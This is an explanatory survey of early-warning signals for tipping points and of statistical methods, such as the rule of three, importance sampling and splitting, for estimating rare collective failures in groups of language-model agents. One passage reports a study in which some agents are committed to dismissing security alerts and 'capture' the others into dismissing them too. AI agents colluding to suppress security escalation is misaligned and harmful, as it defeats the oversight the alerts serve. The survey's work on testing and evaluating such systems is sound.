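*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that researchers make a statistical mistake when they look for warning signals in the records of systems chosen because they collapsed. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction that rested on a similar mistake. A mathematics instructor had testified that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the description of the culprit. But several people in a city of millions might match, so a match does not make guilt almost certain.

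To demonstrate this, they simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. The parameters stayed constant, and 266 populations collapsed purely by chance. Before the collapse, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more consistently in these populations than in the simulations as a whole. A researcher with only the 266 records could therefore have concluded that the signals work. A stricter test, which fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to each record, raised no false alarms.

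Incident logs from AI agents have the same bias, since nobody examines the many groups that ran without trouble as closely. Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid this bias completely. For agents, that means running many copies of a group and analysing all of them, including those in which nothing happened.

The signals can also rise for other reasons. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, notes that variance and autocorrelation can both increase in a simple linear system with no tipping point if the outside noise is correlated and changes over time. Groups of language models have also shown a rise in variance without a critical point. De Nobili found that fluctuations in the average answer peaked at some temperature for all three models on the square grid, including Phi-4-mini, whose agents hardly influenced one another. Checking autocorrelation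 as well should expose this kind of false alarm, because an agent that ignores its neighbours forgets a disturbance at its next turn, so λ stays near 1 however large the fluctuations become.

Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, compared detectors on stock-market data from two crises, in 2018 and 2020. The alarm based on autocorrelation went off in 5 of 38 calm periods and in only 1 of 16 periods that led to trouble. Mullett accepted a detector only if its false-alarm rate was between 3% and 7%, and none passed, including Mullett's own. The rule was strict, because with 38 calm periods a detector could pass only if it raised exactly two false alarms. On a second dataset, of film recommendations, one detector that does not rely on slowing down caught 11% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. This was better than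 chance, but Mullett rejected the detector because its false-alarm rate was below the 3% minimum.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common transitions are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployed groups are approaching one, and a detector catches 80% of them but also raises the alarm for 20% of the rest. It will flag 40 groups correctly and 190 wrongly, so about one alarm in six will be correct. Some of the correct alarms will be for harmless changes, because gradual transitions, such as the Curie–Weiss transition at β = 1, also slow recovery.

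### A lake and ten beehives

The method has had successes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The experiment met most of the conditions because the researchers made the change slowly, knew that a transition was likely and had a control. However, it included only one altered lake and one control lake.

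Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, report a much less encouraging test. They analysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five of the hives were infested with Varroa mites, and four of those collapsed. The five treated hives survived. The table gives the probability that each indicator ranks a failing hive above a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

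| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With ten hives, chance can easily move such a score by 0.2, so even the 0.66 is weak evidence. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but similar trends appeared in healthy ones. The plain average did at least as well as the sophisticated indicators.

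Simulations of a bee colony suggest one of the causes. As the death rate of foraging bees rose towards its critical value, the colony's recovery rate fell only from 0.078 to 0.056 per day. According to the formula, that raises the variance by about 40%. Detecting this change took about 1,600 simulated days, and one simulated year was never enough for a lasting signal. Temperature is also an imperfect measure of the number of bees in a hive, and its fluctuations were strongly correlated, whereas the formulas assume independent shocks.

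Proverbio and colleagues separate three requirements. The system has to be capable of a transition that slows recovery, the data have to be good enough to show the slowing, and the signal has to distinguish systems that will fail from those that won't. The hives probably met only the first. The researchers add that an imperfect alarm raised a month early could still help a beekeeper if it makes preventive action possible.

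### Watching a few members of a network

Monitoring every agent may be impractical, and recent work on simulated networks suggests it may be unnecessary. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated oscillators that each rotate at their own speed but are pulled towards their neighbours. When the pull is strong enough, they begin to move together. This model is closely related mathematically to the experiment in which language-model agents moved around a circle. The simulations used nine networks of 43 to 217 oscillators, and a detector checked one of two indicators for an accelerating rise as the pull increased. The table shows how often it gave a warning before the transition.

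| Members observed | How much each member wanders around its steady rotation | How much the synchrony among the observed members fluctuates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 5, chosen by their behaviour near the transition | 100% | 1% |
| 3 to 5 with the most connections | 91% | 5% |
| 3 to 5 at random | 82% | 2% |
| 3 to 5 with the fewest connections | 35% | 0% |

When the detector monitored a few well-chosen members with the right indicator, the alarm typically came when the pull towards the transition was about 63% of its critical strength. Another indicator worked perfectly when the detector covered the whole network but was almost useless with the same few members. To make the best choice of members, Kato and Masuda had to observe the whole network once, close to the transition. They also could not measure false alarms, because they increased the pull towards the transition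 in every simulation.

Another shortcut, which removes the need for a long record, is to measure how much the members differ in a single snapshot. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that this spread is the sum of two parts: the permanent differences between members and the random fluctuations. Only the fluctuations can grow without limit near a tipping point. In a group where agents have different roles or numbers of contacts, the permanent differences may hide this growth or even shrink as the transition approaches. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) proposes subtracting each member's own baseline, recorded far from the transition. This improves the spread in particular as a warning sign, but does little for more elaborate statistics such as skewness.

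Masuda's theory also implies that a snapshot cannot reveal a fluctuation that moves every member by the same amount. This is a serious problem when agents copy a majority they can all see, because the whole group then shifts together. In the example with 1,000 agents, the variance of the group's lead rises tenfold between β = 0 and β = 0.9, while the spread of votes within a typical snapshot falls by about 1%. To detect the rise in variance, a tester would have to follow the group over time or compare snapshots of many copies of it.

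### The claim that collapse comes without warning

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, make a stronger claim. They argue that a wide class of systems with feedback, including AI models trained on their own output, loses its diversity in a sudden jump that no warning signal can precede. In their main model, P(s) is the share of option s among N options, and each round changes it to

(1 − b)·P(s)^a / Σ P^a + b/N,

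where the sum runs over all the options. An exponent a above 1 exaggerates the lead of popular options, and b is the share of fresh choices spread evenly over all of them. An even spread becomes unstable at a = 1/(1 − b). With 50 options and b = 0.003, that is about 1.003, and the leading option's share then jumps from 2% to about 82%. Truong and Truong conclude that slowing down, which they associate with continuous transitions, cannot occur.

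Their own proof of the threshold contradicts this, because it shows that each round multiplies a small deviation from the even spread by (1 − b)a, which reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. According to *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026), if each round multiplies a deviation by f, the correlation between rounds is f, the variance is σ²/(1 − f²) and the recovery time is −1/ln f. The example with 50 options shows textbook critical slowing down, with recovery taking about 9 rounds at a = 0.9 and about 330 at a = 1. The variance at a = 1 is about 125 times its value at a = 0.5.

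A system can recover slowly before it jumps, as the fold in Fukushima's calculation shows. Truong and Truong themselves list folds in ecosystems among the cases where warning signals work. Solving their equation for this example shows that the collapsed state does not exist until a reaches about 1.0013, when recovery already takes nearly 600 rounds. This weakens their conclusion, because noise cannot push the system into the collapsed state well before the threshold.

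Their mapping to AI suggests a better reason why a collapse might come without warning. It concerns a single model that repeatedly trains on its own output, where the parameter a is one divided by the sampling temperature. At the temperatures they consider, 0.7 to 0.9, a is between 1.1 and 1.4, so training usually starts beyond the threshold and there is no gradual approach to observe. They tested the theory on a tiny language model with a 50-token vocabulary, where the threshold was about 15% higher than predicted.

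The paper does not test whether the rule describes interacting agents, but it could apply roughly to agents that choose among options by popularity. The agents that used public wikis copied usernames about in proportion to their popularity (a = 1) and invented 7% of their words (b = 0.07), which gives a multiplier of 0.93, somewhat below the threshold. The fit is loose because the invented words did not come from a fixed list. The rule also predicts a jump only when there are at least three options. With two, the transition is gradual, as it is with majority copying.

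### Evidence from language-model groups

No published study appears to have tested whether these signals can forecast a transition in a group of language-model agents. The closest is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated communities of GPT-4o agents. Each agent chose a factory to work in every day, could give to or attack others, and left the community if it ran out of resources. In the runs relevant here, communities started with 3 to 33 agents, and prompts suppressed one human value in about half of them.

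Zhang and colleagues used the recorded population changes to estimate two levels for each condition: the population at which a healthy community settles, and the lower one below which it tends to collapse. A smaller gap between them means a more fragile community. They then calculated the correlation between successive days in the communities that had not collapsed.

| Value suppressed | Gap between the two levels | Correlation between successive days |
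|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 agents | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 agents | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 agents | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 agents | 0.958 |

The four conditions fall in the order that critical slowing down predicts, with the highest correlation in the most fragile communities. This order would occur by chance one time in 24, but both columns come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence. The correlations also don't behave like simple recovery rates. If 0.958 measured steady recovery, the correlation after ten days would still be about 0.65, but the measured value had turned negative by about then.

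The comparison was also made after the fact, between fixed conditions, whereas a forecast would have to be made while a community's conditions were getting worse. The groups with stubborn agents would be good for testing such forecasts, because De Marzo and colleagues have already located their tipping points. An experimenter could fix the alarm rule in advance, slowly add stubborn agents to only half of the groups, and count how often the alarm goes off in each half before any group tips.

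## How many ordinary test runs a rare collective state requires

Even without a reliable warning sign, a tester can run the same group of agents many times and count how often it ends badly. This works well for an outcome that occurs in one run out of five, but poorly for one that occurs in one run out of ten thousand. The rarer outcome can still matter because an operator may deploy far more groups than anyone tested.

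### What a clean record supports

Let p be the chance that a run ends in the outcome of interest. A single run avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 300 group tests has only about a 3% chance of seeing the outcome at least once. If an operator then deploys 100,000 such groups, about ten should produce it, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. This gap in scale is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

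The same formula gives an upper limit on p after n clean runs. A tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives a limit of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. The table uses the exact formula, which also works for small numbers of runs.

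| Runs without the outcome | Highest probability still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Many results on language-model groups fall in the upper half of this table. For example, De Marzo and colleagues recorded 20 unanimous runs with GPT-4 Turbo, a result still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Average performance is much easier to measure than the rate of a rare failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that about nine runs per agent are enough to detect an improvement of two percentage points in a benchmark score. However, nine runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 28% at the 95% confidence level.

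The rule can also be too cautious, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this gets worse when someone combines several limits. Suppose a tester looks for ten different failures in the same 300 runs and finds none. Adding the ten limits of 1% gives a 10% limit on the chance that a run has at least one of the failures. But none of the 300 runs had any of them, so the rule applied directly gives a limit of 1%.

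So far p has been the same in every run, but deployed groups differ in their prompts, tasks and members. Jones and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding the outcome, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose 1% of an operator's configurations fail in one run out of a hundred and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. Repeating one configuration measures its failure rate precisely but reveals little about the others. A tester who runs 300 different configurations once each therefore has a 3% chance of seeing a failure, while one who picks a single configuration and runs it 300 times has less than a 1% chance.

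### A run counts once

One run of a simulation with 1,000 agents can produce tens of thousands of individual choices, but only one collective outcome. Because the agents respond to one another, their choices are not independent tests of whether the group will go wrong. The choices are still useful for measuring how an agent responds to its peers, but when estimating how often the whole group ends in a particular state, the sample size is the number of runs.

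Separate runs may share too much to count as independent observations. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 ten-round runs that tested how opinions in a group become more alike. The runs covered three models, four topics and several conditions, but used only three random seeds. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, their first opinions, the order in which they spoke and the layout of the random networks. According to the paper, the results show consistency across this set of conditions, not that they generalise. If an outcome had appeared in none of the 468 runs, the upper limit on its probability would be 0.6% if every run were independent and 63% if each seed counted as one observation. The right limit lies between these figures, and adding new seeds would tighten it more than testing new conditions with the same seeds.

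Run length also matters. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had groups of twelve Llama 3.1 8B agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts, with six members committed to dismissing them. They called a group captured if at least three quarters of the other agents chose dismissal for three rounds in a row. In one condition, none of four groups was captured within 20 rounds, but captures occurred in a set of 60-round runs. Runs without capture are therefore evidence only about runs of the same length, and four would be weak evidence even then.

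### What a run costs

Suppose that N agents take T turns each, and that every turn involves a prompt with a tokens of instructions and b tokens for each agent in the group. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A run then processes about

N × T × (a + bN)

tokens. If every agent reads everyone's vote, the cost grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The next table assumes ten turns, 100 tokens of instructions, five tokens per listed vote and a price of $1 per million tokens.

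| Agents | Tokens per run | Cost of 300 runs | Cost of 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 175,000 | $53 | $5,250 |
| 1,000 | 51 million | $15,300 | $1.5 million |

Running twenty times as many agents costs about 290 times as much. Price has already led De Marzo and colleagues to leave Claude 3 Opus out of their measurements at different group sizes.

These agents answer with a single letter, but agents that do real work read and write far more, and their runs can take hours. The groups that built a fantasy game in Anthropic's experiments worked for 12 hours, so 30,000 such sessions would take 41 years if run one after another. An operator could run many at once but would still have to pay for them all.

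### Waiting for a group to switch

Some rare outcomes depend on how long a group runs. In the majority-copying model, a group with a majority force β of 1.2 settles at a split of about 83 to 17. The rules favour neither option, so the reverse split is also a stable state. The group can switch between the two by chance, but only if the minority gains many votes against the pull of the majority.

At a split of 65 to 35, for instance, the minority gains a vote only 0.90 times as often as it loses one. Over the whole way from the settled state to an even split, these odds average about 0.93 per vote. A group of 50 has to shift by about 16 votes and a group of 1,000 by about 330, and the odds multiply with every vote. The total is an exponential factor, e^(cN), that lengthens the wait. If m is the settled margin, here 0.66, the barrier per agent is

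c = −½ ln(1 − m²) − ½βm²,

which comes to about 0.024 at β = 1.2. Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved an equivalent formula. They showed that the wait, in rounds, is e^(cN)/(β − 1) multiplied by a factor that stays within fixed limits as the group grows. Working out the average wait from the model's update probabilities gives the following figures:

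| Agents | Exponential factor | Average wait for a switch | At one round a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 100 rounds | under 2 hours |
| 200 | 120 | 3,000 rounds | 2 days |
| 500 | 170,000 | 4 million rounds | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 30 billion | 700 billion rounds | 1.4 million years |

A small test group can therefore make a large one look less stable than it is. If 50 agents change sides every hour or two, a tester might conclude that the design cannot hold a decision, even though 1,000 of the same agents would hold one indefinitely.

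The opposite and more dangerous error is to conclude that a system corrects itself because a test group of 50 starts in a bad state and soon leaves it. A group of 1,000 that gets into the same state will stay there. It is better to use small groups to discover which states are possible and large groups to find out how long each one lasts.

Groups in the middle of the table can look safe in testing and still cause regular trouble in deployment. A group of 500 has about a 1% chance of switching in a month, so a month-long trial of one such group would almost certainly end without a switch. If an operator ran 3,000 of them, about one would switch every day.

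The group's behaviour may not show that a trial was too short. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007) proved in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* that a group confined to one side settles in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of its size. Even a large group therefore soon looks as if it has reached its final state. A tester who stops then has seen the group settle but has covered very little of the time it takes to switch sides.

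The table is based on β staying the same at every group size and every agent seeing every vote. In the older models, β fell as groups grew, which would make large groups switch sooner than the table shows.

### Outcomes nobody has named

The rule of three applies to an outcome that the tester can describe in advance. A group may also end in a state that nobody thought to look for. The Good-Turing method estimates how likely that is from the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once in the test runs.

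Suppose a tester sorts 200 runs by how they ended, and six of them each ended in a state that no other run reached. If the tester treats each run in turn as the one that follows the other 199, its outcome is new in six of the 200 cases. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore that the next run has a 6/200, or 3%, chance of ending in a state not yet seen. If an operator deployed 100,000 such groups, about 3,000 would end in states that never occurred in testing.

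Chance could easily move an estimate based on six runs by a percentage point or two. The estimate also gives only the total probability of the unseen states. The 3% might come from one state or a thousand, and the method doesn't show whether any of them is harmful. If every outcome appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but 200 runs could still have missed a particular state that occurs in up to 1.5% of runs.

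The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the outcomes. De Marzo and colleagues illustrated their first study with 150 Llama 3 70B agents that voted, split into two groups if they disagreed, and repeated the process until the groups held together. If every final list of group sizes counted as a separate state, nearly every run would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. If the only categories were "split" and "did not split", it would probably be zero. The tester has to choose categories that separate outcomes that differ in ways that matter, ideally before seeing the results.

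The method also assumes that the tests resemble deployment. De Marzo and colleagues started 25 Gemma 3 27B groups from an even split on gender and biological sex, and all 25 settled on the same side, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That estimate does not apply to groups that begin with a large majority on the other side, and more runs from an even split would not correct it.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

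Engineers faced the same arithmetic when software began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system at that limit fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. If 10,000 copies ran side by side, a tester would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

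A common proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testing the versions separately would then be enough. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can verify independence at such low failure rates. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate might be once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case.

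In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same problem in 48 versions written by AI agents, also tested on a million inputs. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Versions often failed on the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. Multiplying the failure rates of single agents to show that a whole group will almost never fail is open to the same objection, because it assumes that the agents fail independently.

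Repairs increase the amount of testing needed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can show that it didn't. An operator who rewords a prompt after a bad group test also needs another long series of clean runs, because the earlier ones came from a different system.

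Faster computers have helped with part of this. Looking back after about twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast simulation now allows very extensive testing. The doubt then is whether the simulation and the program that judges its results can be trusted. For example, simulations of the naming game from the response tables of Flint et al. take so little computing that they can be repeated millions of times, but the results would be only as good as the tables. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

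Another option is to need less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper mentions a British guideline for nuclear power stations that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability. For groups of agents, this would mean limiting the damage a group can do before an outside safeguard intervenes.

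### What prior knowledge can add

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how far a clean record should change someone's beliefs. For an observer who knew nothing beforehand, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean test runs, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 will all be clean and a 0.3% chance that the next 100,000 will be.

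In the simplest version of their formula, a prior belief has the same effect as adding b runs without failure to the t₀ already observed, and the chance becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). If prior knowledge is worth a million clean runs, the chance that the next 100,000 will be clean is about 91% with or without the 300 tests. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief, so that belief needs good evidence of its own.

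A good track record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a company's methods have produced n safe systems out of n, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will be safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe systems, the chance that the next will be unsafe is still about 8%, even if it is similar to the old ones.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when no event has been observed. After 300 clean runs, the expected failure rate is 0.33% under one standard choice and 0.17% under another. Among 100,000 deployed groups, that would mean about 330 or 170 failures. The paper recommends openly using all the available information instead of choosing a deliberately cautious figure.

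For groups of agents, the best prior knowledge would be a tested theory of how they influence one another. In the majority-copying model, 300 runs of 100 rounds without a switch can rule out only average waits shorter than about 10,000 rounds. The formula gives an average wait of 700 billion rounds for 1,000 agents at β = 1.2, but that figure is extremely sensitive to the measured value of β. If β were really 1.1, the exponential factor would fall from 30 billion to about 800, and the average wait would fall to about 38,000 rounds, or less than four weeks at one round a minute. The 300 runs would still show no switch about 45% of the time, so they could easily fail to reveal the error.

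## Sampling methods that make rare failures frequent enough to measure

A tester who wants to estimate how often a group fails has to see it fail many times. If the failure has a small probability p and the tester runs n ordinary group tests, about np of them will fail, give or take √(np). The estimate of p therefore has a relative error of about

1/√(np).

Estimating the failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, which means 100 million runs if p is 1 in a million. For 50 agents that answer with a single letter, at $1 per million tokens, those runs would cost $17.5 million, nearly all of it spent on runs without a failure.

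Physicists and engineers have had two methods for dealing with this problem since the 1950s. Importance sampling changes the system so that it fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the change. Splitting does not change the system, but concentrates the effort on runs that have already moved towards failure.

### Changing the odds and correcting for them

*Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains importance sampling with a coin that lands heads once in 80 flips. To measure that probability, one can instead flip a coin that lands heads once in 8 flips and count each head as a tenth of a head. A thousand flips of the original coin give about 12 heads, with a relative error of 28%, while a thousand flips of the second coin give about 125 heads, with an error of 8%. The original coin would need about 11,000 flips to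 reach the same accuracy.

The same correction works for a language model or a group of them. Let y be everything the agents write in a run, p(y) its probability in the original system and q(y) its probability in the altered one, which statisticians call the proposal. Let Φ(y) be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate from N runs of the altered system is

(1/N) Σ Φ(y)·p(y)/q(y).

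Each failed run y counts toward the estimate with weight p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original system can.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be too low in almost every batch of runs. Suppose a group can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, and a proposal makes the first happen in half of all runs but leaves the second as rare as before. A batch of 1,000 runs then usually contains about 500 failures, all with the same tiny weight, and gives an estimate of 1 in 2 million, half the true value. Repeating the batch almost always gives nearly the same answer. About one batch in 2,000 will include the second kind of failure, and its estimate will be about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times too high.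 These rare overestimates make the long-run average correct, but nearly every tester would report a figure that looks precise and is too low.

Dean and Dupuis warn in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) that a badly chosen proposal can perform much worse than ordinary sampling. The problem may not appear in the results until the sample is enormous.

### Probabilities down to one in a billion

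The best test of importance sampling on language models so far comes from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained a copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. They then sampled texts from the copy and weighted them with the formula above. Most of their 319 events were harmless, such as a particular word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could check the estimates against accurate values calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, even for events as rare as 1 in a billion.

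The team compared how many samples each method needs for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small, their method needed about 1,100 samples, while ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Training the copy takes a lot of computing, but even including that, their method was more than 800 times as efficient for these words.

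That figure comes from a favourable case. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters, and the savings in samples were generally smaller on the only other model tested, a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. The gains also shrank when an event required three words instead of one. The best gain was 35-fold when the words had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For six of the ten three-word events, training the copy used more computing than it saved. In the worst case, the method used about 146 times as much computing as ordinary sampling, which could easily measure the event because it occurs about once in 150 texts.

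Events that can happen in any order are harder because the copy has to produce all the orders in roughly the right proportions. If training favours some orders, the others seldom appear and have large weights, like the second kind of failure in the example. Yang and colleagues stress that the weights they observed cannot prove that the copy covers paths it never produced.

They also found that relative mean squared error, a standard score for such methods, can hide this fault. For one odd token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were scattered and mostly too low, yet the score showed its largest improvement over ordinary sampling on that token. An estimate of zero adds only 1 to the score, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81, so a method that usually misses the event can look excellent. The team therefore measured error in factors of ten and treated an estimate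 of zero as an infinite error.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead builds its proposal by shifting a model's internal activations towards harmful answers. The method can also switch back to the original model partway through a response, which keeps the importance weights from varying too much. Yang and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold gain for harmful outputs with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

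### Breaking a rare event into likely steps

Splitting needs no altered model. It needs a measure of progress towards the failure, such as the number of agents that have changed sides, and a series of levels on that measure. In the version called fixed-effort splitting, which *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes, the tester uses the same number of runs at every stage:

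1. Start n runs and continue each one until it reaches the first level or ends.
2. Note the fraction that reached the level, and save the state of each of those runs at that moment.
3. Start n new runs from saved states picked at random, with fresh randomness, and continue each until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat until the last level, which is the failure itself, and multiply the fractions together.

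The product estimates p because a run can reach the last level only by passing all the others. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Bréhier, 2015) expresses the probability of the rare event as the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second given the first, and so on. For a given number of stages, the estimate varies least when a run that reaches any stage has the same probability of passing it.

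A failure with a probability of 1 in a million can be divided into six stages, each with a probability of 0.1 once the previous stage has been reached. Estimating the probability of one stage from n runs gives a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n), or 9/n. When the errors are small, the relative variances of the six estimates add up to 54/n. A relative error of 10% is a relative variance of 0.01, so each stage needs 5,400 partial runs, or 32,400 in total.

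| Probability of the failure | Ordinary runs for a 10% error | Stages of 0.1 | Runs per stage | Partial runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 6 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 9 | 8,100 | 72,900 |

When a failure's probability falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, ordinary sampling needs a thousand times as many runs to measure it, while splitting needs little more than twice as many. For the 50 agents in the cost example, the 32,400 partial runs would cost at most $5,670. A tester who only wants the right order of magnitude can use 300 runs per stage, or 1,800 in all, with an error of about 44%.

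These figures assume an ideal case in which every state saved at a given level has the same chance of going on to fail, so it does not matter which ones the tester copies. They also assume that the copies are as varied as a fresh set of groups at that level would be. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the measure of progress.

### An ocean that almost never tips

Climate scientists have used splitting to estimate the chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation collapses. This system of currents carries heat north, and simulations suggest that it has a second, much weaker stable state. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model with about 10,000 variables. Random changes in the supply of fresh water could push the circulation from one state to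 the other with no change in average conditions, which is a kind of jump that warning signs miss.

One study used a version of splitting that sets its levels as it runs. The method starts 25 simulations, discards the one that has come least close to collapse, and replaces it with a copy of one of the others. The copy starts from the moment when the simulation it was copied from first got closer to collapse than the discarded one ever did, and continues with new random changes. This repeats until all 25 have collapsed. Each replacement multiplies the estimated probability of collapse by 24/25, so about 450 replacements correspond to a probability of 1 in 100 million. Ordinary testing would need 100 million simulations, on average, to produce one such collapse.

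With 100 repetitions at each setting, the method estimated probabilities from about 1 in 100 down to about 1 in 100 million. The results depended heavily on how the team measured progress. With an obvious measure, the strength of the current at one place in the north, all 100 repetitions failed once the random changes were weak enough. The 25 simulations had become copies of very few ancestors, none could progress further, and the estimate was zero.

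At a moderate noise level, the average over repetitions was misleading in a subtler way. It stayed near zero for the first 60 repetitions, then rose when a couple succeeded. Someone who had stopped at 50 would have concluded that a collapse was far less likely than it is.

The ideal measure of progress is the probability of eventual collapse from each state, but that is what the simulations are meant to estimate. Esclapez and colleagues approximated it by starting with strong noise, under which collapses were common, and recording the route they took. They then reduced the noise in steps and updated the route each time. The resulting measure worked best throughout, though it was still well short of ideal. When they also added a slowly growing flow of fresh water, single estimates of the probability of the rarest collapses had a spread of nearly ten times their average, so even the mean of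 100 repetitions was uncertain by about 100%.

For collapses more likely than about 1 in 100,000, ordinary simulation reached the same accuracy as splitting with less computing. But splitting produced over a hundred times as many examples of a collapse, which helps in studying how it happens. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) lists similar work on other ocean models, from a few connected boxes to a climate model of intermediate complexity.

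### The same difficulty in language models

Splitting also applies to text, because a partly written answer is a run in progress. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) paused a model at intervals, sorted its unfinished texts into bins, and continued about the same number from each bin. To do this, they removed some texts from crowded bins and duplicated some in sparse bins, weighting the texts so that each bin's total probability stayed the same.

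In one test, a 33-million-parameter model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story. When the bins were based on how toxic the text was so far, the method needed about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words. When the bins were based on the model's internal activations early on and on toxicity later, it needed about half as many. Random bins were worse than either and gave an estimate of zero in 91% of repetitions.

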